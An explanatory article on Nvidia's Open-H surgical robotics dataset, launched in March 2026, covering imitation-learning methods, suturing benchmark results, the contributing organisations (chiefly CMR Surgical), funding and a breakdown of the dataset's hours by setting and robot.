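# Open-H and Nvidia's surgical robotics initiative

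## Surgical robots and learning from recorded movements

Open-H-Embodiment (Open-H) is an open collection of recordings from medical robots that the chip company Nvidia published in March 2026 with universities, hospitals and robot makers. It holds about 780 hours of video, paired with records of how the robots moved. Nvidia and its partners have used the recordings to train GR00T-H, a model that moves surgical instruments, and a family of simulators that predict what a surgical camera will show. The aim is to give surgical robots, which today have very little autonomy, some ability to act without a surgeon's hands on the controls.

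### Teleoperation and the levels of autonomy

In most robotic surgery, the robot only carries out the surgeon's hand movements, an arrangement called teleoperation. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified view from an endoscope inside the patient, and moves two hand controllers. Software turns those movements into movements of the robot's arms at the operating table, which hold instruments inserted through small incisions. The surgeon gives other commands with foot pedals. The recordings in *Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2023) include the use of a clutch pedal, which lets surgeons recentre their hands while the instruments stay still, a pedal for moving the camera, and one for the electric current that cauterises tissue. The best-known teleoperated surgical robot is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci.

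Researchers grade surgical robots' autonomy on a scale that ends at Level 5. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper that presents the dataset, places surgical robots almost entirely at Level 1, robot assistance. A Level 1 robot may steady the surgeon's movements, but the surgeon controls it continuously. At Level 2, the robot performs a preprogrammed action within one task. At Level 3, it also draws up a plan for the individual patient, and the surgeon approves the plan. A Level 4 robot would make decisions and carry them out under a surgeon's supervision, and a Level 5 robot would need no surgeon.

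*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identifies 49 surgical robots from a December 2023 search of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. It grades 42 of them at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. One of the Level 2 robots removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete. The TSolution One, a Level 3 robot, plans a joint replacement from the patient's anatomy and mills the bone while the surgeon watches.

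Grades of surgical autonomy vary between papers. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) puts plain teleoperation at Level 0, and *Surgery 4.0* rates bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. On any of these scales, the more autonomous machines mostly follow a fixed plan on tissue that stays roughly in its planned position. A robot can't sew soft tissue this way because the tissue shifts and stretches with every touch. This is the main reason researchers have turned to learning from recordings.

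### From a recording to a policy

*SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which a robot picks up a suture needle from a silicone pad. The left gripper grasps the needle near the tip and passes it to the right gripper, which has to take it near the base with the curve facing away from the camera. A person demonstrates this at the console of a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), the research version of the da Vinci. Thirty times a second, a computer stores images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments. It also stores each gripper's position, orientation and jaw angle, and the position the operator was asking for. These numbers are the *kinematics* of the pick-up. The same pick-up on another surgical robot, such as CMR Surgical's Versius, would produce different numbers because that robot has different arms, instruments and cameras and reports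 movement differently. Roboticists call each such robot body an *embodiment*.

A *policy* is a model that takes in what the robot observes and outputs the robot's next movements, such as lowering an instrument slightly, turning it a little, or closing its jaws. *Imitation learning* builds a policy from demonstrations. In its simplest form, the training program gives the model an image from a recorded pick-up, compares the model's output with the movement the operator made, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It repeats this across all the recordings.

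When the policy runs by itself, a small error can take the gripper slightly off every path in the demonstrations. The next image is then slightly unfamiliar, the next movement is worse, and the errors compound. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that reduces this problem, called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). An ordinary policy estimates p(a_t | o_t), the probability of the next action *a* given the observation *o* at time *t*. ACT estimates p(a_t, …, a_{t+k−1} | o_t), the probability of the next *k* actions together. If the policy carries out each chunk in full, a task of 1,000 steps takes only 1,000/*k* decisions. To keep the motion smooth, ACT instead predicts a new chunk at every step and averages all the overlapping predictions for that step. In tests without the averaging, success over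 four simulated settings rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, about two seconds of movement.

The original ACT model is small, with around 80 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues trained it from scratch for each task in about five hours on one graphics card. With 50 demonstrations, it pushed a battery into a remote control in 96% of attempts. It threaded a cable tie through a loop in only 20% of attempts, even with 100 demonstrations, partly because the thin black tie was hard to see against the background.

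A *vision-language-action model* is a much larger policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the needle", and outputs movements. Developers usually build one from a model that has already learned from web material to relate pictures to text. Google's RT-2, an early example, divides each component of a movement into 256 steps, so it can output a movement as a short string of numbers, much as it outputs words (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023, *Open X-Embodiment*). Later models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, use a separate module to generate continuous movements.

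A *world model* takes the current camera image and a proposed movement and generates images of what the camera would show next, such as the jaws closing on the needle or beside it. Developers can use one to test a policy before putting it on a real robot.

### What a video leaves out

Surgical video is far more plentiful than surgical kinematics, but video alone gives a policy less to learn from because it shows the results of the surgeon's commands without the commands themselves. With one camera, it is hard to tell how far the gripper moved towards or away from the lens, and a shift in the picture can come from the instrument or the camera. Force is even harder to judge, because a gripper that holds a needle loosely can look the same as one that squeezes it. Zhao and colleagues recorded the position of the operator's controls rather than that of the robot, because the gap between the two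 determines how hard the robot pushes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, measured how much the missing movements matter. In their simpler needle task, one instrument had to grasp and lift the needle. They trained ACT on 500 dVRK demonstrations on a silicone pad, then added 500 clips of real operations without kinematics. Their software estimated the missing movements by fitting a three-dimensional model of the instrument to each frame and calculating the change between frames. As a control, they used the same clips with every movement set to zero. They also tried doubling the number of pad demonstrations instead of adding clips.

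| Training data for ACT | Silicone pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pad demonstrations | 17/20 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| 1,000 pad demonstrations | 19/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 |
| 500 demonstrations + 500 clips, movements estimated | 17/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| 500 demonstrations + 500 clips, movements set to zero | 16/20 | 2/20 | 2/20 |

The policy trained on the pad almost never worked on tissue, and more practice on the pad did not help. Real surgical images helped a great deal when paired with estimated movements, even though the estimates were off by about 6 millimetres and 4 degrees on a separate test set. Across the three types of policy that Chen and colleagues tried, clips with estimated movements raised success on tissue by an average of 16.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for clips with zeros in place of the movements. The zeros teach the policy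 to hold still whenever it meets real tissue, so this comparison probably understates what video alone can contribute.

In *Surgical WAM* (2026), a model trained first on surgical video without recorded movements, and then on a fixed set of demonstrations with them, did better than a model trained only on the demonstrations. The second stage still needed recorded movements. *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025) needs them too. It uses a world model to generate new surgical video and a second model to infer the movements in it, and the second model has to learn from recordings where the movements are known. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes recordings with actions as scarce, and as essential for training world models that respond to movements.

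Recorded kinematics can be inaccurate because many surgical robots move their instruments with cables, which stretch and slacken. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the joint readings unreliable, and that an instrument's movement can differ from the one the controller commanded.

### How general robot models did at suturing in 2025

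By 2025 several vision-language-action models could handle household and factory objects on a range of robots. Haworth and colleagues tested whether that skill carried over to surgery. They recorded 1,890 demonstrations on a dVRK: 628 of picking up the needle, 310 of driving it through the pad and 952 of tying the knot. In 454 of the demonstrations, the operator started from a failure, such as a badly held needle, and recovered from it. They then fine-tuned three general models (π0, Nvidia's GR00T-N1 and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of the open-source OpenVLA), giving each a final, smaller round of training on the recordings. They trained ACT from scratch on the same recordings.

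Each policy attempted ten sutures with the needle in varying positions. A separate model chose the instruction for each stage, and a person marked on the screen where the needle should enter and leave. After a failed step, someone reset the robot by hand, so every policy got ten tries at every step. A whole suture counted as a success only if nobody intervened.

| Policy | Pick-up | Needle through | Pull thread | Tie knot | Whole suture |
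|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| π0 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| GR00T-N1 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Nelson and colleagues cite this result as the reason surgery needs its own data. They write that ACT significantly outperformed all three general models, but the original analysis found a significant lead only over GR00T-N1 and OpenVLA-OFT. ACT's lead over π0 narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.018 against a threshold of 0.0167.

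The two groups also explain the result a little differently. Nelson and colleagues attribute it to the differences between surgery and the everyday tasks on which the general models had trained. Surgery involves soft tissue instead of rigid objects, endoscope pictures, and long sequences in which a mistake may be irreversible. They consider the models' design adequate, while Haworth and colleagues leave open whether it was. Haworth and colleagues suggest that a small, uniform dataset favours a small model, and that π0 beat GR00T-N1 because π0 had trained mostly on two-armed robots, which resemble the dVRK more than GR00T-N1's humanoids do.

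One side experiment casts some doubt on the idea that surgical data will fix the problem. π0 was given an extra round of training on 20,000 surgical recordings, mostly of gallbladder removal, before being fine-tuned on suturing. That version succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts at individual steps, against 21 for the standard π0 and 11 for a version with no earlier robot training. With only ten attempts per step, these differences are uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. If surgical training does help a large model, it may require more variety than one robot and one main procedure can offer, which is the premise of Open-H. GR00T-H, a later model trained on Open-H, completed 5 of 20 whole sutures on this benchmark.

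ACT's advantage also depended partly on familiar wound shapes. On shapes absent from the training data, it completed 18 of 40 steps, down from 30, while π0 went from 21 to 19. Both models did much worse under new lighting or with different instruments, but ACT stayed ahead.

Large general models can do well at some surgical tasks. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to grasp a trailing suture thread, an assistant's job during an open operation. π0, with about 3.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 75% of 20 trials and ACT in 50%. The robot was a cheap open-source arm with an ordinary gripper, much closer to the machines in π0's earlier training than a dVRK is. On the dVRK, π0 still did worse than ACT in 2026. In Chen and colleagues' needle task, it managed 12 of 20 pick-ups on the pad, while ACT managed 17. These results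 suggest that the unfamiliar robot hurt the general models' performance at least as much as the surgical task did.

### Small datasets and the case for pooling

Until recently, researchers had little surgical data to close that gap. For over a decade the standard collection was JIGSAWS, which has about 3 hours and 103 recordings of practice tasks on a da Vinci. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) added about 7 hours of mock gallbladder removals. It covers every arm of the robot, the surgeon's hand controllers and the pedals, whereas JIGSAWS omits the endoscope arm and the pedals. SutureBot contributed about 6 hours. The largest, *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, January 2026), has about 20 hours of gallbladder removal on a dVRK, cut into some 18,000 short recordings. The four datasets total about 36 hours, and each comes from one type of robot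 at one institution.

Laboratories in other areas of robotics had already responded to a similar shortage by pooling their recordings. O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. To train one policy across robots, they represented each robot's movement with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same seven values could produce quite different motions on two robots.

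Pooling the recordings still helped, but not in every case. RT-1-X, a small policy trained on recordings from nine of the robots, beat the laboratories' own methods on four of five robots with little data, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the small model did worse with the mixture. It succeeded 73% of the time on Google's robot, compared with 92% for the same design trained on that robot alone. RT-2-X, a far larger model with 55 billion parameters, reached 91%. O'Neill and colleagues also asked Google's robot to perform skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. Training on the pool raised success from 27.3% to 75.8%, and removing the other robot's recordings lowered it to 42.8%, which is good evidence that the skills had transferred between the robots.

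Surgical robots fit the favourable case because each has little data of its own. But O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots with very different sensors or ways of moving, and most of their recordings show grippers picking up and placing objects. Their results do not show whether a cable-driven instrument inside a body would gain as much.

Surgical movement data is also harder to collect. A robotics laboratory can buy a research arm and start recording the same week. According to Nelson and colleagues, a hospital team has to satisfy safety protocols, an ethics review board and patient privacy rules before recording anything, and then extract movement data from a commercial robot with a proprietary design. Chen and colleagues add that manufacturers often restrict access to the kinematics. Academic groups have therefore worked mostly with research systems such as the dVRK, on silicone and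 animal tissue. The robot's maker is the obvious source of movements from real operations, and one maker, CMR Surgical, supplied nearly two thirds of Open-H.

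## What Nvidia launched in March 2026 and who takes part

Nvidia announced Open-H on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose, as one of four new tools for healthcare robotics. GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases open physical AI models for healthcare robotics* reproduces the announcement. The four tools were:

- Open-H, the dataset itself.
- GR00T-H, the vision-language-action model for surgical robots trained on Open-H.
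- Cosmos-H, a family of models that generate surgical video from text, from reference images or video, or from a robot's movements.
- Rheo, a software template, or "blueprint", for building simulated hospitals in which developers can test how robots, people, equipment and supplies would move around.

These tools work alongside Isaac for Healthcare, a platform that Nvidia already offered to developers of medical robots. Developers use it to build a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a robot, its instruments and a patient's anatomy. The simulated robot practises a task such as suturing or cutting, which produces artificial training data. Developers use this data to train a policy, or to fine-tune an existing model such as π0, and then move the policy to a real robot. In *Introducing NVIDIA Isaac for Healthcare*, Nvidia gives an example that ends with a policy running on a dVRK.

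Even with the platform, developers did not have enough recordings from real robots. In *Driving AI-Powered Robotics Development with NVIDIA Isaac for Healthcare*, Nvidia named this "robotic data gap" as one of developers' main difficulties, along with simulating tissue and medical sensors realistically and getting policies trained in simulation to work on physical machines. Open-H addresses the shortage directly, while Cosmos-H addresses the realism of the simulation. Conventional surgical simulators have trouble with soft tissue, reflections, blood and smoke, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Leads Collaboration Building Foundation for Physical AI in Healthcare*. A model that learns from real video does not need a programmer to describe each of these effects.

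### Who gave data, who built the models and who uses the tools

Nvidia named six companies as early adopters of its healthcare robotics tools. Three of them gave no data to Open-H, and Virtual Incision, which did give data, was not one of the six.

The clearest record of who contributed data is the Open-H page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where Nvidia (2026) lists 33 organisations. Nelson and colleagues also break the dataset down by contributor. Their author list is less reliable for this purpose because they credit every author with contributing data. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, has four co-authors on the paper but is not listed as a contributor on Hugging Face. The paper's credits are more useful for the models, since they show which authors worked on the methods, software and tests. The only evidence about who uses the tools comes from Nvidia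 and the companies themselves.

| Organisation | Recordings in Open-H | Credited work on methods, software or tests | Announced use of Nvidia's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMR Surgical | Nearly two thirds of the total | Tests | Cosmos-H |
| Rob Surgical | About 9 hours | None | Adopter, no details |
| Moon Surgical | About 7 minutes | None | Adopter, no details |
| Virtual Incision | Yes, from its MIRA robot | None | None |
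| Johns Hopkins University | About 54 hours | Methods, software and tests | Not applicable |
| Technical University of Munich | Yes, including ultrasound | None | Not applicable |
| Johnson & Johnson MedTech | None | None | Isaac for Healthcare and a Cosmos-based model |
| PeritasAI | None | None | Isaac for Healthcare and Rheo |
| Proximie | None | None | Cosmos-H |
| Medtronic | None | None | Exploring Nvidia's hardware and simulation |

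CMR Surgical is the only company in the table with all three kinds of involvement. It supplied close to 500 hours of recordings, two of its employees were on the team that tested the models, and one of the tests used its Versius robot. CMR also uses Cosmos-H to generate artificial surgical video and to try out new policies for future versions of the robot, according to its press release, reproduced in Surgical Robotics Technology's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI with NVIDIA*.

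The other robot makers gave far less. Rob Surgical contributed six long recordings of operations with its BiTrack robot, and Moon Surgical 65 short clips of its Maestro robot guiding the camera during operations. Three more companies are listed as contributors but not mentioned in Nvidia's announcement: the Chinese robot maker Tuodao, the medical imaging company ImFusion, and Semaphor Surgical, a start-up with ties to Johns Hopkins.

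Nvidia and Johns Hopkins did most of the work on the models. Nelson and colleagues credit the methods to three people at Nvidia and two at Johns Hopkins, and the software to two at Nvidia and one at Johns Hopkins. The Technical University of Munich had a larger part in setting up the project. Dianye Huang, one of the six joint first authors, helped conceive the project and prepare the data, and Nassir Navab supervised. The university's recordings include an ultrasound dataset with force measurements, which few other contributions have.

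Johnson & Johnson MedTech is a customer for the simulation tools. It makes Monarch, a robot that works through the body's natural passages, and is developing a version for urology. The company uses Isaac for Healthcare and a model based on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of general-purpose world models, to produce training data for that robot. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Open Sources First GPU-Accelerated Medical Physics Simulation Framework* (July 2026) describes the same work as building digital twins of Monarch, with simulated anatomy and kidney stones. Nvidia has not said that Johnson & Johnson uses Open-H or GR00T-H.

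PeritasAI and Proximie are developing systems to support surgical teams in the operating room. PeritasAI is using Isaac for Healthcare and Rheo to train humanoid robots that would track instruments and implants and help staff coordinate sterile work. Its partners are the simulation company Lightwheel and the AdventHealth hospitals. Proximie is using Cosmos-H to train models that combine views of the room with video from inside the patient. These models are meant to interpret what is happening during an operation and give the surgical team information, and none of their announced uses involves moving a surgical instrument.

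### Medtronic's part

The day after the launch, *CMR Surgical outlines role in NVIDIA’s surgical robot training initiative* (Law, 2026) named Medtronic, Hexagon Robotics and the robot maker KUKA as participants in Open-H. Medtronic's participation would matter a good deal to Open-H because the company is one of the world's largest medical device companies and makes the Hugo surgical robot.

There is no evidence that Medtronic gave any data to Open-H. The company is not on the list of contributing organisations, and the dataset paper gives no Medtronic affiliation for any author. Hexagon and KUKA are also missing from both the contributor list and the author affiliations. Several recordings feature KUKA arms, but universities and hospitals that use the arms contributed those recordings.

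Law's list probably comes from a broader press release that Nvidia issued at the same conference, *NVIDIA and Global Robotics Leaders Take Physical AI to the Real World* (Nvidia, 2026). The release lists Hexagon, KUKA and Medtronic among more than a dozen companies "building on NVIDIA technology". Most of these companies make factory robots, humanoids or software for them, and the release does not mention Open-H.

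According to that release, Medtronic was "exploring" IGX Thor in March for use in surgical robots. IGX Thor is a computer that Nvidia sells for building into industrial and medical machines. It has safety functions for equipment that works near people, and Nvidia promises a ten-year product life in *NVIDIA IGX Thor Robotics Processor Brings Real-Time Physical AI to the Industrial and Medical Edge*. A company could put the computer in a surgical robot without using any of the new models or data.

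*NVIDIA Launches Open-Source Medical Physics Simulation Framework* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Medtronic's heart valve and structural heart business was exploring Medical Physics Simulation, which Nvidia released on 22 July 2026 as an addition to Isaac for Healthcare. Nvidia says the business wanted to generate data for research on steering catheters, using simulated X-ray images.

Medtronic's *A new era for surgery with real-time AI* (2026) presents the other link, a product called Touch Surgery Aide. It is a computer platform for the operating room that uses Nvidia's hardware and three of its software packages. Its first application for robotic surgery, which the FDA has cleared, works with the Hugo. The application analyses video and warns the surgeon when certain instruments leave the camera's view, while the surgeon continues to control the robot. Medtronic's announcement does not mention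 Open-H or GR00T-H either.

Medtronic is therefore an Nvidia customer that is considering buying more. It may hold recordings valuable to Open-H, since surgeons have used the Hugo in tens of thousands of procedures, but it has not announced any plan to share them.

### How the project was organised and funded

Open-H began with a steering committee of Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins, Nassir Navab of the Technical University of Munich, and Mahdi Azizian of Nvidia. All three are senior authors of the dataset paper, as is Sean Huver of Nvidia. SurgRob's *Article intro* (2026), a blog post by a member of the consortium, credits Nvidia and "the Hopkins folks" with the coordination.

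The committee opened the project to other groups. The organisers published a guide to contributing data, with examples and software for converting and checking recordings, rather than sending out one standard recording system. This suited laboratories and companies that had already built their own equipment around very different robots. It also meant that the contents of Open-H depended heavily on what each group had or chose to share, which helps explain why one company's contribution is so large.

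At launch, *The First Healthcare Robotics Dataset and Foundational Physical AI Models*, by Huver, Nelson and colleagues, reported 35 organisations and 778 hours of data. Nelson and colleagues later reported more than 50 institutions and 780 hours. Since the amount of data hardly changed, most of the apparent growth in membership probably comes from a different way of counting. The later paper lists exactly 50 affiliations, including more than one for some organisations. For instance, Vanderbilt University and its medical centre are listed separately, as are ETH Zurich and its AI centre.

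The organisers want the collection to keep growing. Huver and colleagues invited the community to help with a next stage, in which recordings would also include what the operator intended and how the action turned out. Nvidia hosts and maintains the dataset, while the steering group and the wider Open-H community are its official stewards. In practice, Nvidia therefore controls the main public copy, although outside groups have a say in the project.

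Public money paid for much of the research behind the recordings. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and ARPA-H, an American agency that funds ambitious health research. Krieger held grants from all three. Other contributors received support from the European Research Council, the German Research Foundation, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and public bodies in China, Hong Kong, Hungary and Poland.

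The paper ties most of these grants to individual researchers, and at least some had purposes well beyond Open-H. One German author's funding came from 6G-life, a research project on communications networks. Open-H therefore drew together work that many governments had already funded separately, which makes its total cost hard to estimate. A company that repeated the work alone would have to pay for much more than the final stage of collecting and converting files.

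### What Nvidia and CMR stand to gain

Nvidia says it wants to supply every stage of robot development. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at GTC that "every industrial company will become a robotics company", and described Nvidia's combination of computing, open models and software as the foundation for that industry. Giving away healthcare data and models fits this strategy because developers need computers to use them. The page for Nvidia's *GR00T-H* lists five compatible processor families, all made by Nvidia. A robot maker that adopts the model may buy Nvidia chips to train it, more chips to run simulations, and an IGX Thor to put in the finished robot.

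Nvidia also argues that openness is especially valuable in medicine because developers who can inspect a model and its data can reproduce results, find weaknesses on different anatomies and build evidence for regulators. This argument is reasonable and consistent with the commercial one, since developers are more likely to build a product on Nvidia's hardware if the open models help them prepare it for approval.

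CMR was already a prospective buyer of that hardware. MedTech Spectrum's *CMR Surgical Adopts NVIDIA IGX THOR for AI-Powered, Surgical Robotics* reports that the company announced in October 2025 that it was evaluating IGX Thor for the Versius. Chris Fryer, CMR's technology chief, presented the data donation partly as a demonstration of the Versius, saying CMR was "well-placed to share" because the robot was the most software-driven on the market.

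Fryer later gave a more practical reason, saying that open models let CMR build on shared knowledge. CMR gets a surgical model already trained on recordings from its own robot, without developing the model alone, but competitors can train on the same recordings. That may be a good exchange for a company competing with Intuitive Surgical, which is much larger and has decades of experience. By July 2026 CMR was using the collaboration in its marketing, showing surgeons how its newer Versius Plus might predict the course of a procedure (*CMR Surgical and NVIDIA showcase future of intelligent surgery with Versius Plus* (2026)).

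Nelson and colleagues, who created the dataset, open their paper with the promise of autonomous medical robots, which they hope will relieve a shortage of surgeons. CMR instead describes technology that supports surgeons, helps with complex tasks and improves training. It links the work to the five billion people who, by its count, lack access to safe and affordable surgery. CMR sells to surgeons, so it has an obvious reason to prefer this description, but the description is also closer to what the models can do now.

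These commercial interests extend to the research itself. Five of the paper's authors list Nvidia as an affiliation and six list CMR. The formal declaration of competing interests covers only three people, none of them from either company:

- Axel Krieger co-founded Semaphor Surgical.
- Filippo Filicori, a surgeon, receives consulting fees from Boston Scientific and Johnson & Johnson, and has had research grants from Intuitive Surgical.
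- Allison Okamura of Stanford has also had research grants from Intuitive Surgical.

All the other authors declare no competing interests. The listed affiliations show who works for Nvidia and CMR, but the declaration alone doesn't show everyone who could benefit from good results. The six people credited with testing the models came from Nvidia, Johns Hopkins and CMR. Two of them had also worked on the project's design, methods and software, and no outside group took part in the tests.

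## What the Open-H dataset contains

Open-H contains 780 hours of recordings in 125,815 episodes, according to the June 2026 version of the dataset paper by Nelson and colleagues. The episodes are divided among 119 smaller datasets, most of which hold one group's recordings of one task, such as tying knots or moving blocks between pegs. The paper's inventory lists the robot, setting, cameras and length of each dataset. Readers can add up its rows to check the paper's general statements, several of which need qualifying.

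Huver and colleagues gave a total of 778 hours at the launch, but other published totals differ. Nvidia lists 750 hours and 120,000 episodes, or 4.5 terabytes, on the dataset's Hugging Face page. An April version of the paper gave the total as 770 hours in some places and 780 in others, and the number of institutions as 49. The best figure is 780 hours, because the inventory's rows add up to that. The differences are too small to affect what anyone could train with the data.

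The number of episodes is a poor guide to size because episodes vary widely in length. The average is about 22 seconds, but Rob Surgical's recordings of bowel operations run for about an hour and a half each, and recordings of one block-moving exercise from the University of British Columbia average less than a second. The number of datasets also depends on how the organisers grouped the files. For example, the entry for Hong Kong Baptist University combines 46 smaller datasets of simulated ultrasound.

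### Where the recordings took place

Nelson and colleagues sort the recordings into five settings. Clinical recordings come from operations on patients, and in vivo recordings from living animals. Ex vivo recordings use tissue outside a living body, such as a pig's gallbladder. Benchtop recordings use artificial models, such as a silicone pad, and simulated ones come from software.

| Setting | Datasets | Hours | Hours without CMR Surgical | Largest contribution apart from CMR's |
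|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 11 | 499 | 10 | Bowel operations and a hysterectomy, Rob Surgical (9 hours) |
| Benchtop | 57 | 119 | 108 | Steering a colonoscope, University of Texas at Austin (19 hours) |
| Simulation | 18 | 84 | 84 | Pulling tissue aside, Hong Kong Polytechnic University (53 hours) |
| Ex vivo | 27 | 75 | 75 | Gallbladder removal, Johns Hopkins (17 hours) |
| In vivo | 6 | 3 | 3 | Guiding a camera and holding tissue, TU Dresden (2 hours) |
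| Total | 119 | 780 | about 280 | |

Real operations make up 64% of the hours, which is unusual for a robot dataset with kinematics. But 98% of the clinical hours come from CMR's Versius robot. The other clinical recordings include six from Rob Surgical and a few minutes each from Moon Surgical, the University of Tennessee and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

Most contributors worked on the benchtop, where a laboratory can repeat a task hundreds of times without a patient or an animal. Benchtop work therefore makes up almost half of the datasets, though only 15% of the hours.

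Only about 43 of the 75 "ex vivo" hours show surgical instruments handling tissue. The other 32 or so come from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where a general-purpose robot arm worked with an ultrasound probe and a needle. The names of two of the datasets suggest that a fish ball and a grape stood in for tumours. These recordings may still be useful for learning to guide a needle by ultrasound.

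### The Versius recordings

CMR's contribution, Versius-500, totals 501 hours in the inventory. It covers four operations and a standard training exercise called peg transfer, in which the surgeon picks up small blocks, passes them between instruments and places them on pegs.

| Versius recordings | Episodes | Hours | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal (prostatectomy) | 10,329 | 169.1 | 59 seconds |
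| Removal of the womb (hysterectomy) | 7,432 | 122.1 | 59 seconds |
| Repair of a groin hernia | 7,286 | 119.5 | 59 seconds |
| Gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy) | 4,792 | 78.7 | 59 seconds |
| Peg transfer on the benchtop | 696 | 11.3 | 58 seconds |

The four operations account for 489 hours and the exercise for about 11. Versius video runs at 60 frames a second, compared with 30 in most of the other recordings, so CMR's share of the images is even larger than its share of the hours.

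Nelson and colleagues describe Open-H as covering everything from "complete multi-hour clinical procedures" to single movements, but the episode lengths do not fit the first part of that description very well. Steps in an operation vary greatly in length, yet the average episode length is almost the same for all four operations and the exercise. CMR or the organisers therefore almost certainly cut the recordings into pieces of about a minute, regardless of what the surgeon was doing.

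Nvidia does not explain on the dataset's Hugging Face page whether users can reassemble the pieces into whole operations. Longer recordings may exist. According to the paper, a team labelled 13 episodes of hernia surgery by hand, totalling about 32 minutes, or two and a half minutes each. The team either chose unusually long episodes or worked from video cut in a different way.

The cuts hardly matter for a policy like ACT, which predicts about two seconds of movement at a time, because a one-minute clip still contains many examples to learn from. They matter much more for a model that has to decide which step of an operation comes next. Nelson and colleagues point out that a single image often does not determine the surgeon's next action, which also depends on what has already happened, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. A one-minute clip leaves out most of that context.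 The labels released with some of the Versius recordings restore part of it by naming the stage of the operation.

Rob Surgical's six recordings look much more like complete procedures. Five show the removal of part of the colon and average 96 minutes, and the sixth shows a hysterectomy and lasts 79 minutes. They are the only clinical recordings in Open-H that run uninterrupted for more than a few minutes.

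The paper does not report how many patients, surgeons or hospitals the Versius recordings come from. Assuming one to two hours of video per operation, a rough guess is that the 29,839 clinical episodes come from 250 to 500 operations. The number of operations matters because episodes from the same operation show the same patient and surgeon in similar lighting, so a model would learn less from them than from an equal number of episodes from different operations.

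### What remains without CMR

Open-H contains about 280 hours of data besides the Versius recordings. Of these, 84 hours are simulated, around 54 are ultrasound, and 30 involve flexible endoscopes, the steerable tubes doctors use to look inside the stomach or bowel. About 115 hours come from physical surgical robots other than the Versius.

That is still much more than the 20 hours in ImitateCholec, the largest earlier collection. Nelson and colleagues write that Open-H is more than ten times the size of previous work. Without the CMR data, this would still be true if every kind of recording were counted, but the recordings from physical surgical robots alone would be about six times the size of ImitateCholec.

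Some of the 115 hours come from earlier datasets. Open-H includes 1,452 of SutureBot's 1,890 recordings and 3.5 hours of mock gallbladder removals from CRCD, about half of that dataset's expanded version. The 17 hours of gallbladder removal from Johns Hopkins probably make up most of ImitateCholec. Having these recordings in one collection is useful, but the amount of new data is somewhat smaller than the totals.

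The remaining hours are also concentrated among a few contributors. After CMR, the largest are Johns Hopkins with 54 hours, Hong Kong Polytechnic University with 53 and the Chinese University of Hong Kong with 41. These three and CMR supplied 83% of all the hours. Most of the others gave less than ten hours each, and several gave less than one, including Virtual Incision, which contributed 22 minutes of its MIRA robot picking up a needle.

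About 620 hours of Open-H show surgery or surgical practice with physical instruments, and CMR supplied 81% of them, more than the nearly two thirds usually given as its share. MedTech Spectrum's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI to Support the Future of Robotic Surgery* repeats the company's own description of its share as "the majority of surgical data", which is accurate and, if anything, an understatement.

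### Twenty kinds of robot, five of them not physical robots

Nelson and colleagues count 20 robot platforms. Of the 20 different entries in the inventory's robot column, 15 are physical robots, four are simulators, and one is a set of hand-held laparoscopic tools. The 15 physical robots include the dVRK and its newer variant, the dVRK-Si, as separate entries.

| Robot | Hours | Main content |
|---|---|---|
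| Versius | 501 | Operations on patients |
| dVRK and dVRK-Si | 95 | Suturing, practice tasks and work on animal tissue |
| Simulated dVRK | 60 | Pulling tissue aside, passing needles, moving blocks |
| UR5e, a general-purpose arm | 34 | Needle insertion guided by ultrasound |
| Three flexible endoscopes | 30 | Steering through models of the stomach and bowel |
| Surgical training simulator | 16 | Gallbladder removal |
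| Franka Panda, a general-purpose arm | 11 | Ultrasound scans of models |
| Simulated ultrasound robots | 10 | Finding and scanning a target |
| BiTrack | 9 | Operations on patients |
| Torin | 6 | Suturing and cutting liver tissue |
| da Vinci Si and Xi | 5 | Practice tasks and a few minutes of operations |
| KUKA LBR iiwa, hand-held tools, MIRA and Maestro | 3 | Suturing, needle pick-up and guiding a camera |

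The paper's summary gives 40 hours for industrial arms, while the inventory lists about 47. Either way, only the Versius, dVRK and dVRK-Si have more than 50 hours of data from physical machines. Several of the other robots have about as much data as a single laboratory could record in a few days.

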